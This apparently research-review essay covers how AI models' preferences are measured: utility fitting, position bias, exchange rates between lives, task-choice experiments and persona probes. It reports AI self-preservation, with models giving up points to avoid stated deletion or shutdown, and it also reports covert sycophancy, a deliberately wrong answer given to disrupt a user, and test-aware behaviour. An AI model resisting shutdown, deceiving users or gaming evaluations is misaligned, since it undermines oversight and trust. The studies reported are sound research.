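In another example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and claimed that the right answer would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. An observer who saw only the letter might have inferred that Gemma wanted to deceive the user. The explanation makes it more likely that Gemma was trying to refuse while following the instruction to answer with one letter, though it may have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to stop itself from adding a disclaimer.

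Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions as well as produce text. If a coding agent writes that a file is safe to delete and then makes a backup, the backup is some evidence of what the agent believes. When a model that only produces text contradicts itself, an observer has no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

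## Choice experiments on language models

Many researchers ask a language model to choose between two options and repeat this with many pairs, without examining the model's internal states. If one set of utilities fits nearly all the choices, they attribute those utilities to the model.

In earlier, smaller tests, researchers gave GPT and other models a few budgets to allocate, much like the shopping problems economists use to test GARP. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such studies from 2023 and 2024 as showing that models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks. Pairwise questions can test a wider range of preferences, because an option can be anything that fits in a sentence.

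### From choices to utilities

Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over translating a recipe 73% of the time, and translating a recipe over sorting a list 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts these rates into utilities with the formula

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(x)}+e^{u(y)}}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with $\beta$ set to 1. A rate of 73% corresponds to a utility gap of 1, so we can give the list a utility of 0, the recipe 1 and the poem 2. The formula predicts the model will choose the poem over the list 88% of the time. If the real rate is close to 88%, one set of utilities fits all three pairs. If it is 60%, no set fits exactly, and the fitting program returns the closest one. Researchers often report the results on the Elo scale, where a utility gap of 1 is about 174 points and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

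The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. It supposes that the value of an option to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher value at the time, so

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the three tasks have equal variances, this model predicts a rate of 89% for the poem over the list, almost the same as before. But it can also give each option its own variance. If the value of translating a recipe varied a great deal, choices involving the recipe would be closer to even than its average value suggests. Bradley–Terry has only one number per option and cannot represent this.

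### Order effects

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Researchers can include this in the Bradley–Terry model by adding a constant $\alpha$ for the first position:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})}=u(\text{first})-u(\text{second})+\alpha.$$

Suppose the poem is worth 1 more than the recipe and $\alpha$ is 2. With the poem listed first, the log-odds of picking the first option are $1+2=3$, so the model picks the poem 95% of the time. With the recipe first, they are $-1+2=1$, so it picks the poem only 27% of the time. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives the utility gap, 1, and half their sum gives the position bias, 2.

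A simpler method is to ask in both orders and average the rates. The poem then wins 61% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.45. Both methods rank the poem first, but they give different estimates of how strong the preference is. Averaging makes sense if the model chooses by position when it has no preference between the options. Subtracting $\alpha$ makes more sense if position shifts an existing preference by a constant amount.

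Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, and they defend this with an example. Asked to choose between \$3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to \$10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to \$1,000, it chose the car in both orders. This is what we would expect if GPT-4o answers "A" when the options are about equally good. But a constant bias toward "A" would look much the same in this example, since it too would change the answer only when the options are close. Averaging also improved the fit of the utilities for many other models.

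### Choices between described outcomes

The main experiment in *Utility Engineering* used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, usually asking each question ten times. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and checked its predictions against choices they had held back.

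Larger models had more definite preferences, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss.

The low figure is good evidence against random choice, but the test is easy for any system that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Almost nobody would have cyclic preferences among an asteroid impact, a gift of \$10 and a fall in global poverty. Three outcomes of nearly equal value would be a much harder test of consistency.

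In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. However, answers to hypothetical questions like this have no consequences, so the open-ended result mainly shows that models often give the same answer when asked in two different ways.

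The most disturbing results are the exchange rates, which the researchers estimated by varying the number $N$ of people or things in an outcome and fitting a curve of the form $a\ln N+b$ to the utilities. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These figures may partly reflect beliefs. The question is about the state of the world that an outcome implies, and news that ten people in a town have escaped a flood also implies that the town has flooded. If a model treats a rescue in one country as a sign of worse trouble than a rescue in another, it could prefer news of the second rescue while valuing the lives equally.

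### Neutral answers and other formats

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o's apparent ranking of countries came from the lack of a neutral option. They asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. They conclude that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask the questions.

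*Utility Engineering* offers a partial reply, observing that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, even though its forced choices favour them. GPT-4o could therefore be giving a neutral answer because it has learned to do so on sensitive subjects. But the answer could also be accurate, in which case the forced choices show only how GPT-4o breaks ties.

Choices between groups of unequal size would help separate these explanations. If GPT-4o really trades ten American lives for one Japanese life, it should save one person in Japan rather than five in the United States, even when it can answer neutrally. If it saves the larger group whenever the numbers differ, nationality affects its choice at most when the numbers are equal.

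Khan and colleagues also changed details that should not affect a preference. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the answer's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. In another test, the models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the average rating on three of six cultural dimensions.

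By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts with typing errors. Long software logs before the question made little difference either. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high while many choices between outcomes of similar utility change. The robustness checks also kept the forced choice, so they did not test the effect of a neutral option.

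### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all these experiments, the model's answer has no further consequences. Wang and colleagues instead required 20 models from ten providers to choose between two tasks and start the chosen one in the same reply.

One experiment gave models a choice between a short version of a job and a version with twice as many items. Three of the jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (inventing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Models might choose the shorter version just to write less, so the experiment compared tedious and creative jobs that required the same amount of text. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious. This tendency rose with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering ($r=0.83$).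 Among the nine that do not reason first, the trend was weaker and could be due to chance ($r=0.58$, $p=0.10$).

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and point out that developers have little reason to train it into a model that customers will use for tedious work. But the models may also have been trying to avoid mistakes. Sorting 160 words gives a model many more chances to make a definite mistake than sorting 80, whereas an extra metaphor can be dull but not exactly wrong. Researchers could test this explanation by offering tedious jobs that the models never get wrong, or by telling the models that mistakes do not matter.

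In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from the website Quora, and the models labelled them for 15 features, such as how much a good answer could help. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over such a question about six times in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that can pick its questions can avoid disappointing anyone. The experiment does not show that a model would flatter the user if it had to answer. The labels may also reflect something else, such as how hard a question is to answer tactfully.

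The models' favourite questions were what the researchers called leisure questions, which nearly every model preferred to all nine categories of real questions. To make them, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. A language model labelled 336 of 400 free essays as contemplative in tone. The models may like reflection, or they may tend towards the kind of text they produce most readily, both when writing freely and when choosing a question.

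The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of professional work from 44 occupations. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The researchers cut off the models' work after 300 tokens to save money, but did not tell the models beforehand.

When a model has to do the task it chooses, its choice is better evidence of preference than an answer about a hypothetical choice, because it determines what the model does next. But having to do the work does not by itself make the choice a sacrifice, as spending money is for a person. Sorting a long list is a sacrifice only if the model already prefers not to do it, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

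Developers run similar tests. Anthropic has reported task preferences in the system cards (the technical reports published with new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover only Claude models and five features of a task: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

### Should position bias count as inconsistency?

Like *Utility Engineering*, the study of 20 models found fewer cycles in more capable models. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was $-0.67$. But some models had very large position biases. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1.

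A bias of this size produces cycles regardless of the tasks. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the experimenter puts the poem before the recipe, the recipe before the list, and the list before the poem. The model will appear to have cyclic preferences. If the order within each pair were random, this would happen for a quarter of all triples, the same rate as if the model chose by coin toss.

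The table shows the results after Wang and colleagues removed the models with a position bias of at least 200 Elo points. With a 200-point bias, the option in the favored position wins about 76% of the time against an equally good one.

| Models included | Correlation between capability and cycles |
|---|---|
| Questions, all 20 models | $-0.67$ ($p<0.01$) |
| Questions, 14 models with weaker bias | $-0.60$ ($p=0.02$) |
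| Professional tasks, 13 models with weaker bias | $-0.25$ ($p=0.42$) |

On the questions, the trend weakened only moderately by this measure. The correlation between the models' ranks, however, weakened from $-0.65$ to $-0.43$, and a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance ($p=0.13$). On the professional tasks, little evidence of a trend remained. Some weakening is expected with fewer models.

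Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all the models because, they argue, cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict how a model will behave. A trader who controls the order of the offers could exploit a model with a strong position bias just as well as one with cyclic tastes.

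The argument is weaker if the question is whether more capable models have more coherent preferences among tasks. A model could rank tasks with perfect consistency but also have a strong habit of picking the first option, and the cycle count would mix the effects of the two. The same study removes position bias when measuring the strength of a model's preferences, so removing it when measuring their coherence would be more consistent. The safest conclusion is that more capable models choose more consistently among these questions, partly because position affects them less.

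### Reading utilities from a model's scores

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the output more random. This is the Boltzmann rationality formula with logits in place of utilities and $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

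*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is formally identical to a random utility model, the type John Rust used for his maintenance manager. The proof adds an independent Gumbel shock, scaled by the temperature, to each logit. The probability that a token then has the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. Economists normally have to estimate utilities from choices, but with an open-weight model they can read them directly from the logits.

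This identity does not show that logits are preferences, because the proof uses only the softmax rule. A spam filter that uses the same rule also fits a random utility model, with one "utility" for labelling a message as spam and another for letting it through. Similarly, any token that a language model is likely to produce has a high utility in this sense. A model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a high logit, but this is not evidence that it would like Paris to be the capital.

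To connect logits with economic preferences, Buchanan and Foster add the assumption that

$$u_i(x)=\kappa V_i(x)+\zeta(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $V_i$ is the value of the option that token $i$ stands for, $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor, and $\zeta$ is the same for every token. This assumption can fail. If $V$ measures how much the model values an investment, it should not change when the investment moves from label A to label B. They therefore test whether the choices behave as a stable $V$ would require.

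Seven open-weight and five proprietary models had to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, answering with a single token and without reasoning first. The table lists the six indices, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Index | What it checks | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Identical investments are equally likely choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
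| Monotonicity | An investment with higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from three separate pairs do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | The preference switches somewhere on a gradual path from a worse investment to a better one | 1.000 |
| Independence | Adding a third, inferior investment leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

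The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Monotonicity only requires a model to favour an investment that is better in both respects. The continuity index checks that the investment loses to a reference investment at one tested point on the path and wins at another, so a model whose preference jumped from one extreme to the other could pass.

Most models strongly favoured one label even when both stood for the same investment. Buchanan and Foster consider this economically harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. It is no longer harmless when the investments differ slightly and position decides between them. Buchanan and Foster removed position effects from most of the other indices by asking each question again with the labels swapped.

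Adding an inferior option also disturbed every model's choices to some degree, as it did with slime moulds and starlings. The lowest score, 0.122 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds between the two original investments, and the highest, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, to a change of about 17%. But Gemma's logits respond nearly forty times as strongly as Llama's to the same difference in estimated value. The same small disturbance in value would therefore change Gemma's odds much more, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

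Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means a stronger aversion to risk. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) All twelve models were risk-averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a safer investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one with 12% and 35%. The formula gives them values of about 5.2 and 7.8 for Qwen, and 3.0 and $-3.6$ for Ministral. Qwen should prefer the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

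To check the method, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as investors with particular levels of risk aversion would. The target levels were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the estimates from new questions were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a decision rule that a model has learned in training. Training also raised the reflexivity index above 0.98 in both copies, so it can reduce a model's inconsistencies on such questions.

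### Two ways of asking for a price

A model's choices between pairs of options can be consistent with each other but conflict with its answers to other questions about the same options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most this person would pay for an item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the two offers equally good.

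Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at \$200 for a plain hotel room and \$260 for a better one, and the hotel charges \$150 and \$180. The person would gain \$50 from the plain room and \$80 from the better one, so the better room could cost \$30 more before the two offers were equally good. If the model's average answer to the direct question about this increase is \$10, no single set of dollar values fits both kinds of answer.

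In the August 2026 audit, the two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the average answers by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements but the worst fit for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which would make disagreements harder to detect. A model with few detected inconsistencies may therefore be consistent or merely noisy.

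These models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the audit does not directly measure their own. It is still a reason for caution about inferring a model's utilities from a single question format. Ford and colleagues note that how much people say they would pay also depends on how the question is framed, and they have not yet compared the models with people.

### What coherence is evidence for

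If one set of utilities fits a model's choices, the choices are not mostly random, and an observer can predict how the model will choose between new pairs. But a program that always picked the alphabetically first option would also have no cycles, and utilities based on alphabetical order would predict its choices perfectly. Rewording the options would expose this program, because its choices depend on the wording rather than on what the options describe. Consistency across rewordings, languages and question formats is therefore better evidence of a preference than the absence of cycles within one format.

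Coherent utilities can also belong to a persona. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and calculated utilities for each one. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Since one model can produce several rankings, anyone who wants to attribute one of them to the model itself needs a reason to treat the default persona differently from the others. Training can also produce another ranking, as it did for the two copies of Llama with different attitudes to risk.

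A model that chooses inconsistently may still have some preferences. If it always takes the poem over the list but switches between the poem and the recipe when their order changes, it may have a definite preference against sorting lists and only a weak one between the other two tasks. A single coherence score would hide this difference. The observer would do better to attribute the preference that holds when order and wording change, and to leave the poem and the recipe unranked.

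## Whether measured preferences carry over to other behaviour

A language model that reliably chooses writing a poem over sorting a list may only have a habit of answering such questions that way. If it prefers writing poems, that preference should also affect its other behaviour. For example, the model might give something up to write a poem, work harder when the reward is getting to write one, or suggest writing one when nobody has offered it a choice.

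If a measured preference does not carry over to a second test, the model may have no preference beyond its answers to the original question. Or it may have a preference that is too weak to outweigh other influences, such as its training to follow instructions. The second test may also be a poor one, perhaps because the model did not believe the reward was real or was already doing its best. A null result is therefore more informative if the experiment also shows that something else can change the behaviour.

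### Points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether eight models would give up points in a game to avoid something they might dislike. The models had to choose 1, 2 or 3, and earned that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points, but in five versions of the game choosing 3 also brought a penalty: a shutdown, a risk of deletion, human oversight, less computing power or fewer capabilities. A sixth version had no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model free time. The penalty or reward ranged in size from 0 (none) to 10, and each model answered 50 times at every level.

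The level had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Only five combinations met the researchers' standard for a coherent preference, which required a large enough effect and either a gradual change or one clean switch. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point whenever the stated risk of deletion was 10% or higher, but showed no trade-off in the other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking the point until the stated risk reached 50%.

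The count of five is probably too low. To qualify as a gradual change or clean switch, a model's choices had to move in the same direction at every step, and with 50 answers per level, chance alone can produce a small reversal. In the deletion scenario, GPT-4o's choices ranged from always taking the extra point to never taking it, yet the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was uneven.

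But some of the trade-offs may be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, taken literally, mean that it accepted a 40% risk of deletion for one extra point. Either it hardly minded deletion or it did not believe the threat, which the researchers had no means of carrying out. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown implies that it avoided choosing 3 about 90% of the time even for a shutdown of zero length. It seems to have reacted mainly to the mention of a shutdown, and much less to its length.

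A model might also avoid deletion only to earn more points later. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against this explanation. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues take as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect only shrank from $-0.20$ to $-0.16$, and the final-round version had a fifth as many answers, so the smaller sample could explain most of the change.

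### Advice and effort

The concern that AI systems will pursue their own goals assumes that they have consistent preferences and act on them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models with consistent preferences acted on them. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much like answering a question about which outcome is better, so it is unsurprising that preferences carried over more easily to advice than to task performance.

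Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on effort more directly. They first measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. A panel of three language models judged the results without seeing what the prompts had promised.

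The table shows the results of this comparison and of three others that tested whether the quality of the work could change at all.

| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to do excellent work | No plea | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
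| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, and its confidence interval runs only up to 53.6%, so any average effect must be small. Neither a larger difference in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped. The models could have done better, because pleas for effort improved their work. They also did not ignore the stated consequences altogether, because harmful ones made their work worse.

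Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way do not act as incentives. Their conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, but it does not show that the models have no preferences between the outcomes. A professional translator may care which charity receives the prize money and still translate equally well for either. The results for harmful outcomes suggest that some values do affect effort, although developers may have trained the models specifically not to help with such causes.

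The models may also have found the promises hard to believe. A commenter on the forum post *Do LLMs have desires* objected that it is difficult to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. One reply was that making the stakes more prominent could reveal to the models what the experimenters wanted, and the models would act on that.

### Stated and enacted preferences

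Other studies compare a model's stated values with its choices. *Alignment Revisited* asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them related scenarios. The share of answers favouring a principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

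Some of these differences are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but would not swerve a car into two people to save five. Someone can consistently accept one death to save five but not two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks or money in a partner, which concerns a belief about people. The scenarios that followed, which differed only in the character's gender, are more revealing. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter, but the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

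In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Wang and colleagues tested models on situations from Reddit posts. They report that the models stated nearly identical values, agreeing with each other much more than people do, but often did not act in line with those values.

The most precise comparison comes from medical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four model configurations for the probability $p$ that a patient had a condition. They separately asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs of these actions are

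$$(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad p\,c_{FN},\qquad c_{D},$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. If these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, the best policy is to rule the condition out when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. By observing where a model switches between actions, the researchers could estimate the relative costs that best explained its decisions. They also asked the model what costs it would use.

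The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal under each set of costs, given the model's own probabilities.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions. Some models also deferred in nearly every case, which a very low cost of deferral easily explains. Even so, the stated costs describe the models' decisions poorly. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

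The fitted costs did not carry over well either. When the researchers put a model's own probability into the prompt, it deferred less often, as if its cost of deferring had risen. A rational agent would have acted as before, since the number only repeated what it already believed. The researchers also gave the models the true probabilities and predicted how much this would improve their decisions, assuming that their costs stayed the same. The predicted improvements correlated at $-0.26$ with the actual ones. When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models' choices therefore looked fairly purposeful within a single prompt, but changing the prompt also changed their purpose.

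There is a similar gap between measured preferences and behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models won for themselves.

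### Whether a hypothetical choice reveals a preference

*Alignment Revisited* calls a model's choice in a scenario a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues, who made models start the tasks they chose, reject this because the model in the driving scenario had no reason to think it was really controlling a car.

This standard works well for preferences about what a model does next, but not for preferences about the rest of the world. For example, researchers cannot put real people in front of a car to test which of them a model would save.

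A hypothetical choice can also be a good sample of real behaviour. No patient's treatment depended on the diagnoses in the medical study, but a hospital that used such a model might send it very similar prompts. To test whether a model answers differently when it takes a choice to be real, researchers could present the same case to some copies as an exercise and to others as a live request. If the answers matched, the objection would be much weaker for that kind of case.

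### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Its choices would then reflect its beliefs about the testers, or a wish to please them, and might not predict its behaviour elsewhere. The points game is especially likely to be recognised as a test, because few real users offer a model one extra point in exchange for a risk of deletion. A model that always takes the point may be indifferent to deletion, or it may have concluded that a well-behaved model should not resist deletion.

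Wang and colleagues acknowledge that test awareness could have influenced their results, but they think it is a smaller problem than in most evaluations, for two reasons. The models had to work on whatever they chose, whether or not they suspected a test, and most of the choices had no obvious right answer. The second reason does not apply to every result. The models strongly avoided obscene questions, by 463 Elo points, and a model could easily guess that testers would approve. The second reason is more convincing for tedious work, where a model trying to look helpful would presumably take the longer list. The models tended to choose the shorter one, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please testers.

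Zhou and Ackerman's design reduces the problem in another way, by mentioning only one outcome in each prompt, so nothing in the prompt showed that the experiment was comparing two. A model might still have suspected a test, but it should have done so about equally for both prompts, so the suspicion alone would not favour either outcome. Comparing two versions of one model, as in the study of reward-seeking during OpenAI's training of o3, has a similar advantage, unless the later version is better at recognising tests.

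### Whose preferences the experiments measure

Anyone who reports that a model prefers poems to lists has to decide what "the model" refers to. It could be the weights, which are the numbers set during training and used in every conversation, or the assistant, the character that the model presents by default. A prompt can replace the assistant with another persona, and each character can appear in many conversations at once, so the preference might also belong to a single conversation.

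Philosophers face the same choice when they ask which part of such a system, if any, is a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates the strongest: roughly, the process that sustains one conversation, a persona within one such process, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model presents it.

The usual methods fit poorly with the idea that preferences belong to single conversations. Mikaelson and colleagues, for example, asked every question in a new conversation and combined the answers. If each conversation had its own preferences, this would be like combining the choices of 550 people to find out what one of them wants. The method makes sense only if the conversations share a preference. Most conversations also contain too few choices for their preferences to be measured separately.

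### A preference vector shared by several personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They measured each model's choices among thousands of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They call the direction in the activations that the probe uses the preference vector.

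In Gemma, this vector also affected choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on the default assistant and then told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones for the assistant, by 4.52 on average, but scored harmful tasks higher for the evil character, by 1.15. WorstFish plays the move that its engine scores lowest. If Gemma had played the evil character that way, it would have chosen harmful tasks while the probe still scored harmless ones higher. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations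 at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen, or at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

The vector worked for other personas too. The evil character's utilities correlated at $-0.15$ with the assistant's, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of $+0.24$. Across six prompted personas, adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance of choosing the task it was added to from about 5% to 95%.

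The vector might track how well something fits the persona's instructions rather than what the persona favours. One piece of evidence against this is that the researchers used the vector to make the evil character choose helpful tasks, contrary to its instructions. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than a preference between tasks. The researchers accept that their evidence does not rule out every such alternative.

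These results bear differently on each candidate:

- **The weights** seem to supply a way of representing preferences that several personas share, but not one ranking that they all share. If every persona were a mask worn by a single agent, one might expect the probes to find traces of that agent's own preferences, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of any. This is fairly weak evidence, because a linear probe could miss them.
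- **The assistant** has a stable ranking. Telling Gemma that it was a helpful assistant produced utilities with a correlation of 0.975 with those it had without any such prompt. But the assistant's preferences were not special in how Gemma represented them, since a probe trained on any of the seven personas worked to some extent on all the others.
- **A prompted persona** has preferences that researchers can measure and change in the same way as the assistant's. The persona can be very slight. Changing one sentence in a ten-sentence biography was usually enough to make the probe's score shift most for the task that matched the new sentence.
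- **A single conversation** matters because its text determines which persona is active. But the same text should produce much the same preferences in another conversation, so the results give no reason to attribute them to one conversation in particular.

Training can separate personas more than prompting does. Gilg and colleagues compared Qwen's assistant with a sadistic character trained into the weights, and found that a probe for either one did not work on the other. But in a smaller Llama model, the assistant's probe did carry over to characters created by training.

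### Persona or underlying model

The case for attributing preferences to the persona rather than to the model is that the persona has a consistent ranking. Someone who knows that Gemma is playing an evil character can predict its choices better than someone who knows only that it is Gemma. Gilg and colleagues add that something probably needs fairly consistent preferences to have welfare that counts morally. On that view, personas are more likely than models to have welfare, although the experiments do not show that either does.

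One argument for attributing preferences to the underlying model is that some of them do not seem to suit the assistant. Wang and colleagues give the example of an aversion to tedious work. But this aversion may suit the assistant after all, because a model that learned what assistants are like from human writing might portray even a helpful one as finding it dull to sort words.

Another argument is that some tendencies resist a change of persona. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. Hiding the social context was more effective than assigning personas at getting them to keep more for themselves. The tendency to share may therefore come partly from something the personas have in common.

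The choice also depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how its chatbot will treat customers can study the assistant, while one worried that users will replace the assistant with another character has to study what the weights can produce. Researchers can repeat a preference test under many personas. If Gemma avoided tedious work as a mathematician, a poet and a villain, it would be reasonable to attribute the aversion to the model, but if only the assistant avoided it, the aversion would belong to the assistant.
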